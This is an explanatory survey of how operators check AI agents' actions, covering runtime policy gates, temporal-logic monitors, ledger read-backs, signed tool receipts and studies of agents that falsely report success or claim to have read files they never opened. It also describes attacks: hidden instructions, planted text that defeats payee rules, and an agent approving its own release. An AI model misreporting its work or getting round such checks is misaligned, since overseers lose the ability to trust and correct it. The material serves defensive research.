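JevAct combines ordinary code with a model's judgement. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the written policy and the descriptions of the tools, and compiles them into checks. For each write tool it produces

- a Python function that works out what the records can settle, such as dates, amounts and counts;
- yes/no questions about the rest, such as whether the customer actually asked for the cancellation;
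- a logical rule that combines the answers, since a policy may allow a cancellation on any one of four grounds.

When the agent proposes a write call, the function runs first. The questions then go to Kev, a decision model, which takes little compute because it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less, so doubtful cases pass. If the function finds a violation or the answers break the rule, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its call.

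After two revisions, JevAct runs the next proposal without checking it. This prevents a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever, but it also means a shop couldn't rely on JevAct to stop a payment.

*Think Before You Act* compares agents built on eleven models with and without JevAct, over three runs of each task. The Airline and Telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The BFCL tasks test sequences of tool calls and have no policy, so JevAct applies two general checks, one of which is whether anybody requested the change. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points. The Airline and BFCL averages are simple means of the published scores.

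| Tasks | Models tested | Solved in at least one of three runs | Solved in all three runs | Models that improved on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 6 | +5.0 | +3.0 | 4 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 8 | +16.0 | +16.9 | 8 |
| BFCL (800 tasks) | 9 | +0.5 | +3.2 | 9 |

The largest gain was on Telecom, where the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5 to 80.7 percent. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model without the gate, rose from 74.6 to 82.5 percent. Agents on Telecom often fail by giving up too early, and the hand-off check looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried, which probably explains much of the gain. On BFCL the agents became more consistent, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but for five of the nine, the number of tasks solved at least once fell slightly.

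Three things limited the Airline results. The hand-off check was turned off because in earlier tests it had flagged 26 percent of hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. The gate also seldom intervened with stronger models, sending back 0.08 proposals per run for Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, the policy covers only some kinds of error. In a set of 260 labelled write calls, 101 were incorrect, but 42 of those broke no rule covered by the compiled questions, because the questions encode the airline's policy and not what the customer asked for. Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones.

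Some of JevAct's benefit may come from giving the agent a second try. *Think Before You Act* tested this by having the gate send back every write call once. For GPT-4.1 on Airline, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs only from 26 to 28 percent, compared with 40 percent for the full gate. For gpt-oss-120b, sending back either every call or randomly chosen calls worked as well as the full gate.

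How the work is divided between code and model also matters. In a single run of the Airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50 percent without the gate, 57.1 percent with Kev's questions alone, 68 percent with the code alone, and 72 percent with both. One run of 50 tasks is too small to show whether using both is better than using the code alone, but it suggests that checks on recorded facts accounted for most of the improvement.

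The Telecom gain also depends on which model plays the customer. It appeared in the main experiment, where GPT-4.1 played the customer, but disappeared when gpt-oss-120b took the role. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). The results are good evidence that a gate can help, but not that it will help by a similar amount with real customers.

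### Rules about what came before

Many gates judge each call mainly on its own. *Think Before You Act* describes AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a shop might write a rule that when the agent calls the refund tool and the amount exceeds $200, a manager must be asked. AgentSpec also supports some rules about history, but a rule that looks only at the current call can't check whether the manager has already agreed.

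Here is a rule that can: for every refund of amount a on order r, there was an approval of a on r within the preceding 24 hours. In symbols,

□ ∀r ∀a ( refund(r, a) → ◆[0,24h] approval(r, a) ),

where □ means "at every point in the run", ∀ means "for all", → means "requires", and ◆[0,24h] means "at some time in the past 24 hours".

The next table applies it to five events, alongside two simpler versions.

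| Hour | Event | Some earlier approval | Earlier approval of the same order and amount | The same, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manager approves $24.50 on order 1043 | | | |
| 1 | Agent refunds $245 on order 1043 | Passes | Violated | Violated |
| 4 | Manager approves $80 on order 1034 | | | |
| 6 | Agent refunds $80 on order 1034 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 30 | Agent refunds $80 on order 1034 | Passes | Passes | Violated |

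The variables r and a prevent an approval of $24.50 from authorising a refund of $245, and the time bound prevents Monday's approval from authorising a refund in December. Metric first-order temporal logic has both variables and time bounds. "First-order" refers to the variables, "metric" to the numerical time bounds and "temporal" to operators such as "at some time in the past".

Programs that check such formulas usually look for violations directly. They search for values of r and a that satisfy

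refund(r, a) ∧ ¬◆[0,24h] approval(r, a),

meaning a refund with no matching approval in the past 24 hours. At hour 1 the answer is order 1043 and $245, which tells the shop exactly which payment to stop. The time bound also limits how much the program has to remember, because it can discard approvals once they are more than 24 hours old.

The rule blocks the refund at hour 30 only because the approval has expired. A second refund at hour 10 would have passed, because the rule doesn't limit an approval to one refund. To block it, the shop needs either another rule or the direct check for earlier refunds at the gate.

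Some monitors count events instead of hours. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies this method to a small demonstration system where a main agent answers questions about the weather and two others say hello and goodbye. One rule requires that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next tool call is a greeting and the one after that is a transfer back. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents produced no violations, but some runs broke the rules when a small Llama model ran the greeting and farewell agents. Counting events works well for checking this kind of order, but it can't express "within 24 hours" because the time between events varies. The count also depends on which events the monitor receives. Ferrando points out that if routine diagnostic events are filtered out, an approval will seem more recent than it was.

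### What a monitor can decide in time

A gate must allow or block a call while the call is waiting, so "not yet decided" is the least useful of the three verdicts introduced earlier. Rules about past events avoid this problem. At hour 6, for example, the gate can check whether the approval from hour 4 is on record, and no later event will change the result.

Rules about the future are different. Take "every refund is eventually settled", where a refund is settled once the money has reached the customer:

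□ ∀r ∀a ( refund(r, a) → ◇ settled(r, a) ),

in which ◇ means "at some later time". As with the single payment considered earlier, no finite trace can violate this rule. No finite trace can satisfy it either, because the agent could always issue another refund that never settles. Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still allow a final verdict. This one fails that test.

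Replacing ◇ with ◇[0,48h], "within 48 hours", makes the property monitorable, because a single late refund permanently violates it. The monitor can close each refund separately when the money arrives, but it needs a clock. If it runs only when a new event arrives, it can't detect a missed deadline until the next event.

Even with the deadline, this rule can't serve as a gate, since nobody knows at the time of the refund whether it will settle. The shop can check its conditions on past events at the gate and check settlement after the action. (Some systems instead estimate the probability of a future violation.) In the evacuation framework, Kekatos and colleagues likewise use only rules about the past and the present state, so later events never overturn a verdict. They acknowledge that the framework therefore can't express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

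A gate can also keep blocking valid actions after one violation. In the five-event example, the agent proposes an unapproved refund of $245 at hour 1 and the gate stops it. The rule must hold "at every point in the run", so a monitor that reads attempts as well as completed refunds will report a violation from then on. If the gate blocks whenever that monitor reports a violation, it will also block the valid $80 refund at hour 6. Ferrando's solution is to check whether the current request is acceptable given the history, and to keep the blocked attempt in a separate audit record. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be simpler, but it could erase approvals that later requests depend on.

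### What the monitors caught

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested temporal rules only on recorded runs. Some recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Others came from STAC, a collection of 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but do damage together. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out.

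The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC chains and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. But they also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 ordinary runs, which is far too many for a gate that blocks whatever it flags. On the banking tasks, where the job is often to send money, they flagged 79.2 percent of the ordinary runs.

This problem comes mostly from the recordings. AgentDojo has no time stamps, and it has no approvals because its users send only one message, at the start. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every risky action, as a list of keywords would. In τ-bench, the policy tells the agent to ask for confirmation, and 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

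Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, gave the same verdicts on the STAC recordings, so the logic engine is probably not the weak point.

Rules with variables made better use of the information in the recordings. One such rule flags a transfer only if the payee is not in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70 percent. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but across 700 ordinary banking runs by many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

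In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five general rules fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 percent, one fired at that call. A gate could in principle have stopped these attacks, but replaying a recording can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

Ferrando examined whether monitors that see different information can control one agent together. In a scripted workflow for handling computer incidents, one monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair. The other checked each outgoing report for secrets and verified its destination. Six of the 34 proposed actions were unsafe. All six went through with no monitors, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. Neither monitor blocked a safe action. Ferrando wrote the script to exercise these two monitors, so the result shows that they can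 work together, but not what share of unsafe actions they would catch in real use.

In a second, more informative test, approvals and reports passed through separate software, and each report needed an approval for the same incident. With full information, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, an approval for one incident authorised a report about another. When the monitors received data only from the reporting software, they missed the approvals and blocked both safe reports. As with the word "accepted", a better formula can't replace the missing information.

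The evacuation study combines three kinds of rule. An aircraft may carry ammunition, and it may cross the front line under a protective medical marking, but it may not do both at once. To enforce this, the gate needs the aircraft's location, its current marking status and its cargo manifest. Kekatos and colleagues use separate monitors for location, timing and text, and combine their verdicts. The location monitor can check, for example, whether a record could reach a partner's computer through any chain of open connections. No single formula in metric first-order temporal logic can express that check for networks of every size, because the chain can be arbitrarily long.

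Kekatos and colleagues tested the three monitors on nine attacks and nine legitimate runs. Seven attacks succeeded against any one monitor, and three succeeded against the best pair. With all three monitors, one attack succeeded if the gate referred uncertain cases to a person, and none did if it refused them. The gate refused no calls in the legitimate runs. A simpler gate in the style of AgentSpec checked each call without its history. It let six attacks through and refused calls in three legitimate runs. The researchers wrote this simpler gate themselves, so it isn't a test of AgentSpec as published.

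They also designed the attacks against their own rules, which favours their monitors. The monitors had no misses or false refusals in a larger set of 400 randomly varied scenarios, but these used the same families of attack. The text monitor is only a list of key phrases, and they acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing.

In a simulation of 400 missions, a scripted planner that didn't know the release rules tried to deliver casualty records. Without the gate, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77 percent of missions, while with the gate it broke no rules and delivered 85 percent of the records. After a refusal, the planner read the reason, then tried another facility or asked for the missing approval, and 80.5 percent of the missions with a refusal still ended in a permitted delivery. In the missions it abandoned, no permitted facility was within reach.

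With a small language model as the planner, the gate also prevented every violation, but each condition had only 12 missions. The gate blocked an average of 4.6 calls per mission even when there was no attack, so it can disrupt ordinary work considerably.

Other evidence on how agents respond to refusals is less encouraging. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which enforcement blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Part of the difference may be that the scripted planner always responded sensibly to the reason for a refusal and usually had a permitted alternative. The τ-bench finding also comes from a single study and needs replication. Still, the share of bad actions that a gate blocks is clearly a poor guide to how many tasks are completed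 properly.

### Whose account the monitor checks

A monitor can apply a correct rule without error and still confirm only what the agent claims. For example, if an approval rule accepts a message in which the payment agent writes "manager approved $245", the monitor checks only that the agent made this claim before paying.

The seriousness of this objection depends on where each event in the rule comes from. The refund event is safe because the gate holds the actual call and can read its arguments. The approval event has to come from the system where the manager clicked "approve", and the settlement event from the bank.

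In the evacuation study, for example, the simulated agent had access to the tools that grant approvals, so it could authorise itself to release a record and then release it. The timing monitor accepted this because an approval was on record. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule so that only an approval from someone other than the agent counts. The location monitor had refused the forbidden release anyway in these tests, which is an argument for combining checks that rely on different evidence.

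An outsider may also be able to write the events that a rule checks. In the AgentDojo recordings, the rule about unknown payees counts a payee as known if its account details appeared earlier in the run. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single line of planted text could make a stranger look like a known payee, which cancelled 94 percent of the alarms on bank transfers. A similar rule about email recipients lost 99 percent of its alarms.

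The fix was to strengthen the rules so that they trusted a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rules caught as many attacks as before with no more false alarms. On recordings without planted text, the weak and strengthened rules gave identical results, so an operator who tests only on ordinary traffic can't tell which set they have. The strengthened rules still fail if an attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

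The objection therefore limits what a monitor can establish from a trace alone, but it doesn't rule out temporal monitoring. Software outside the agent has to record each event and who caused it, with signed receipts or some other method.

Even a genuine approval can be mistaken if the manager saw only the agent's summary, so the gate still has to compare the amount with the order table.

### From policy to formula

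Someone also has to turn the written policy into rules, and the monitor enforces those rules even if they don't match what the managers meant. For example, "Refunds need approval within 24 hours" could mean that the approval must come less than 24 hours before the refund, or that a manager must respond within 24 hours of the customer's request. Each reading produces a different but logically valid formula.

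Language models can do the translation, but not reliably. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL isn't temporal logic, so the rate may differ for rules like those above.

An early version of the check in the JevAct experiments made such a mistake. The Telecom policy requires the agent to turn on roaming if the customer is travelling. The check counted this step as settled if the customer wasn't travelling, but it also did so when nobody had asked her. The compiling model is now instructed not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it.

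The compiled code also had errors, such as reading the message "User not found" as a customer's record. After one round of repairs, the share of correct Airline calls that it wrongly flagged fell from 11.3 to 1.4 percent. JevAct also dropped 17 of the 86 Airline questions because they raised objections too often. Dropping questions reduces false alarms, but it can also remove a requirement that agents do often break.

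People make translation errors too. Kekatos and colleagues say one of their example rules requires a consent "less than 24 h old", but the time window in their formula is [0,24], which also accepts a consent exactly 24 hours old, though this doesn't affect their example. A larger error came from recognising approvals by keywords in tool names. The keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a related error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

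In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando argues that a specification written by a language model should always be formally validated before it is used. Formal validation can show that two rules contradict each other or that a formula can never be true, but not that a formula matches the policy it is meant to enforce, because the policy is in ordinary language. To check that, someone who knows the policy has to look at concrete runs and say which ones the rule should stop.

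Those runs must include legitimate ones. In the evacuation study, the hand-written tests missed a rule that looked up approvals under the wrong name. The attacks in those tests had no approval, so the rule refused them correctly despite the fault. When Kekatos and colleagues generated legitimate variants that had an approval, the gate refused all 33.

A rule can also fail by never applying. If its formula refers to an event called "refund" but the payment system records "refund_issued", the monitor will never report a violation. Counting how many refunds each rule checks would reveal the mismatch on the first day.

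## How can one tell whether an action really happened?

A gate can confirm that the shop owes $245 and release the refund call, but the refund system may still fail to send the payment after returning "accepted". To find out whether the money moved, the shop has to check its records after the call. It can read the refund back from the ledger, compare its records before and after the run, or match them later with the bank's.

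### Reading the refund back

A read-back is a fresh query to the system of record after an action. For the refund, it works as follows:

1. Before the call, the software that runs the agent's tools writes down the change it expects, which is one new refund of $245 on order 1043.
2. It generates a request number and sends this with the call, so that the refund system stores the number in the ledger entry.
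3. After the call, a component outside the agent looks up the request number in the ledger.
4. The component compares the entry's order, amount and status with the expected ones and returns a verdict.

The check uses the request number because a search for any $245 refund to this customer might return last month's refund on a different order.

The harder question is how long to wait before reporting a failure. The database may commit a refund, making it permanent and visible to other programs, well after the refund system replies. If the shop makes 1,000 refund calls, the refund system might drop 10 of them, and 5 percent of the other 990 might take longer than a minute to reach the ledger. A check that waits one minute would then raise about 60 alarms, only 10 of them for dropped refunds. If only one in 1,000 of the refunds that aren't dropped takes longer than an hour, a check that waits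 an hour would raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them for dropped refunds. But the shop wouldn't learn of a dropped refund until an hour after the call.

Until the deadline, the right verdict is "not yet decided". Reporting a failure too early can lead the agent to send the refund again under a new request number, which may pay the customer $490.

An action can also stop halfway. Suppose order 1043 contained a $145 lamp and a $100 mirror, and the refund system refunds each item separately. It refunds the lamp and then loses its connection. A read-back that only looks for any refund on the order will pass, so the check has to add up the refunds and compare the total, $145, with the $245 owed. It should also record which part is missing, because repeating the whole refund would refund the lamp twice.

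### Comparing the records before and after

A read-back checks only for the expected change. If the payment agent refunds the $245 but also cancels the customer's other order, the ledger entry is correct and the read-back passes. The shop can find the cancellation by comparing all of the customer's records before and after the run.

Let B be the set of records before the run, A the set afterwards, and E the set of new records that the run should create. Writing X \ Y for everything in X that is not in Y,

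- new records = A \ B
- missing changes = E \ (A \ B)
- unexpected changes = (A \ B) \ E

Records in B \ A have disappeared, and the shop can likewise compare them with the deletions it expected. An edited record appears in B \ A in its old form and in A \ B in its new form. In the example, A \ B contains the refund entry and the other order with its new status, "cancelled". E contains only the refund entry, so the cancellation is an unexpected change.

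On a live system, other people and programs change records during the run. A colleague might correct the customer's address, and the comparison would report that as a side effect. The shop can limit the comparison to changes made with the agent's login, but it will then miss indirect effects, such as a separate program that removes loyalty points whenever a refund goes through. The comparison also misses effects outside the records it covers, so checking the order database won't reveal an email sent to the wrong person.

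Advani describes two benchmarks that use state comparison to score agents after a run. τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the JevAct experiments, checks whether the final database matches the one the task requires. AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, runs tests on what the agent changed. A benchmark's designers know the correct end state in advance, but a shop has to work it out from the complaint and the order table. Even a correct end state doesn't show that the agent followed the rules while reaching it.

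### Reconciling two sets of records

Reconciliation means matching the entries in two separately kept records at regular intervals. At the end of the month, for example, the shop can match each refund in its customer notes with a payment on the bank statement. An entry may match, differ in amount, or appear in only one record. The shop has to compare individual entries, because an overpayment of $50 and an underpayment of $50 would cancel out in the totals.

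It also matters which two records the shop compares. When the refund system drops the payment, neither the ledger nor the bank statement contains it, so comparing those two finds no mismatch. Comparing the customer's file with the bank statement does, because the false note in the file has no matching payment. Reconciliation can also find a payment that no agent reported, which a read-back would miss if it runs only after a reported action.

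The next table lists the faults each method finds. The read-back queries the ledger for the request number. The state comparison covers the customer's records in the shop's own systems over the whole run. Both take the expected amount from the agent's call. Reconciliation matches the customer notes with the bank statement.

| Fault | Read-back | State comparison | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
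| Refund system drops the payment | Found at the deadline | Found at the deadline | Found |
| Bank returns the payment, but the ledger still shows it as paid | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Refund system pays only $145 | Found | Found | Found |
| Agent repeats the refund under a new request number | Missed | Found | Found |
| Agent also cancels another order | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Agent requests $245 when the shop owes $24.50 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

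All three methods miss the last fault, the decimal-point error from earlier, because none of them takes the expected amount from the order table.

### Receipts for tool calls

Some claims are about what the agent did rather than the state of the records. If the agent writes "I checked the ledger and found no earlier refund", looking at the ledger again can't show whether the agent checked it. To verify that, the shop needs a record of tool calls that the agent can't edit.

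*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates such a record and checks the agent's claims against it. The system relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. If the data change, the hash changes too.

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime, the software that carries out tool calls, runs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an identifying number, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the number of results, the time, and facts extracted from the output, such as names and amounts.
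3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number, writes its answer, and labels each claim with its type and the receipt that supports it.
5. A checker verifies the signatures and compares the claims with the receipts.
6. The user receives the answer with a trust level for its claims.

The comparison depends on the type of claim. If the agent presents a number as direct tool output, the number must match the receipt. The claim "I found no earlier refunds" needs a receipt showing zero results. A statement attributed to a website needs a receipt for fetching a page from that site. For an inference, the checker only tests whether the facts behind it appear in a receipt. Basu took these categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge.

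If the payment agent claims a refund without calling the refund system, no receipt exists and the claim fails verification. If it refunds $24.50 but reports $245, the amount on the receipt doesn't match the report.

Basu's printed signature formula covers the receipt number, tool name, hashes and time. It omits the extracted facts and the number of results, although Basu claims that changing that number would invalidate the signature. Someone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change a recorded amount without invalidating the signature. Signing every field would fix this, as would extracting the facts again from the original output.

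Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 91 percent of the errors, raised false alarms on 4 percent of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Querying the model twice and flagging differences caught 45 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the clean scenarios.

The system caught 94.2 percent of invented tool calls, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing, 89.1 percent of wrong facts and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. It caught fewer inferences presented as facts (82.3 percent) and invented web sources (78.4 percent). Each type had 200 cases, so these rates should average 91 percent, but they average 87 percent.

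The planted errors were mostly contradictions between an answer and a receipt, which is what the checker looks for. Real agents may mislead in subtler ways, such as paraphrasing a tool's output badly. The system also relies on labels supplied by the model. Models included them in 85 to 92 percent of answers, and a dishonest model could label every inference as direct tool output.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

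Signatures protect receipts only if the agent can't use the key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the signing software in a separate process between the agent and its tools, and removes the key from the settings that the tools can read. Each log entry also contains a code computed from the entries before it, so a checker can detect later edits and reordering. None of this helps if the agent can bypass the signing process, for example through direct access to a command line.

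Maxwell's receipts show whether the tool completed a call, reported that it failed, rejected it before running it, or crashed during it. If the refund tool crashes, the receipt records that the call started but didn't succeed. The money may have left before the crash, so the shop still has to check the ledger.

A small language model then picks out the sentences where the agent claims to have completed an action, and ordinary code looks for a successful receipt for the same kind of action and the same target. In tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified 40 calls, ten in each of the four situations.

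Matching sentences to receipts was harder. On 250 saved replies, 122 of them with unsupported claims, the checker was 93.2 percent accurate. But 100 of these replies came from chats without tools, where every claim of a completed action is unsupported. On 60 later runs with live tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 others, for an accuracy of 76.7 percent. Six of the false alarms involved tool names the checker didn't recognize, and seven involved sentences reporting a failed attempt.

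A larger language model, given the same record of executed calls, scored 80 percent on the live runs, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Maxwell removed the receipts from the checker, its accuracy fell to 58.3 percent. So the receipts seem to have mattered more than the choice of checker, though 60 runs is a small sample.

### What a receipt cannot show

Even a valid receipt doesn't show that the tool's answer was true. Basu and Maxwell both say their systems can't detect tools that return false answers, whether by design or through a fault. In Basu's test, 98.7 percent of answers marked "fully verified" were correct, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data.

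The original refund run would produce a valid receipt for the reply "accepted", but that reply doesn't show that the money arrived. The shop can get better evidence about the payment by having the runtime read the ledger after the call and sign a receipt for that query too, since the second receipt records what the ledger contained.

### How often agents report false success

The τ²-bench part of Advani's study covers 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of these, 1,730 failed. A program searched the final message of each failed run for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". It labelled a run a false success if the agent claimed completion and used no phrase associated with failure or a hand-off. Human labels matched the program's on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

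False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system, the figure was 3 percent. Advani suggests that a second party who can verify the result may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes. Hand-offs may also explain part of the difference, because agents on telecom tasks often give up too early and the labelling program counts a transfer to a person as an honest failure.

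False successes ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In AppWorld, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels don't depend on phrases. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", and only failed runs in which the agent had written one of the two words. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of these 1,879 runs, or 75.8 percent. This percentage excludes failed runs with no status, so it isn't comparable with the shares of all failures on τ²-bench. The AppWorld agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

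### Judges and classifiers that read the trace

Operators often ask a language model to read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 τ²-bench runs, with five prompt styles. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when Advani hid the closing message, which tends to mislead judges. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't help. The judge models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

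Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs did better. They used the frequency of words and word pairs, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. When such a classifier flagged the 10 percent of runs it rated most suspicious, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. Among 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs and catch about 50 of the 70.

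Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13 percent of false successes at the same flag rate, but the published figures suggest that the test sets had very different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the precision (the share of alarms that are correct), divided by the recall (the share of false successes caught).

- Classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7 percent
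- Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45 percent

If 45 percent of runs are false successes, flagging 10 percent of runs can catch at most 22 percent of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The gap between 72 and 13 percent therefore exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of runs that are false successes.

The AppWorld comparison has a different problem. A classifier that read the sequence of tool calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. But every run in this test had failed, and the runs differed only in whether the agent falsely claimed success or admitted failure. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The result is therefore poor evidence against judges. The classifier's score shows that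 it can separate false claims of success from admitted failures, but an operator needs to separate false claims from true ones.

The classifier's clues are still useful. In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success had typically made many calls to read data but had not changed any records. If a task requires a payment and the runtime has no receipt for a payment call, the claim of success is false, and showing this doesn't require a classifier.

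The τ²-bench classifiers also depend heavily on the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.79–0.83.

These classifiers recognise patterns associated with false success but don't check the records. They can help a shop choose which runs to investigate first, as Advani recommends, but the shop still has to read back the records to establish whether the money moved.

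### Newer coding agents

More capable models haven't eliminated the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were asked to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and the files were small enough for each model to take in at once. Smyth and colleagues used the log of tool calls to determine which files the agents had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

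In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 percent, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 percent, it didn't disclose the gap, although its instructions were to report how it chose what to review. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, for a total of 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews. The mix differed by model: Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but didn't disclose the gap in 54. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 61 and admitted the gap in the rest.

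Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of files opened, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A log of tool calls can disprove an agent's claim to have read every file, because that claim is about its own actions. The log can't show that the agent understood the files, or even that it read each one to the end.

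The same problem occurs in real software projects. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from recorded conversations between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2 percent). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond the evidence, so the category is broader than false success.

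In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine had discarded every database command. The agent had edited the code, so a receipt for the edit would have been valid. Restarting the server revealed the failure because it tested whether the code worked.

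Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3 percent. Resolving a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, is stronger evidence for language-model judges than Advani's results. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the trace, guided by a list of common reporting errors. On 419 reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.1 percent, a score that combines precision and recall and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model, given only a simple instruction to find unfaithful claims, scored about 13 points lower.

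The detector had an easier task, though. Like the human annotators, it judged whether the records supported each claim, whereas Advani's judges had to predict whether the final database was correct. If the records are misleading, as with "accepted", a claim can agree with all of them and still be false.

### When every action succeeds and the task still fails

Robot benchmarks are useful here because they record the physical result separately from the agent's commands and final report. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs to control simulated robot arms, and a hidden program checks whether they completed the task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. In the other 20, it claimed success in 3, admitted failure in 14 and made no claim in 3. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 13 of 38 failures with one set of surrounding software and in 11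 of 41 with another.

Opus often ran out of time or tool calls before it could report anything. Among the failures that ended in an explicit claim, Opus's claim was false in 13 of 27 and 11 of 23, compared with 3 of 17 for Astra. Lyu and colleagues also found failures in which the robot completed the motions the agent had commanded but didn't achieve the result the task required.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and fail to report a task they have completed. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the state of a simulated home separately from the agent's final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4 percent of episodes and both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1 percent. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 39.9 percent of episodes but did both in only 17.4 percent. It often kept acting after reaching the goal until it ran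 out of steps. An agent that doesn't recognise a completed refund might pay it again, so a read-back is useful even when the agent hasn't claimed success.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about checking individual actions. Its 30 simulated tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi and finding a fake coin with a balance. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9 percent. Of all completion claims, 26.0 percent of Claude Code's and 21.8 percent of Codex's were false.

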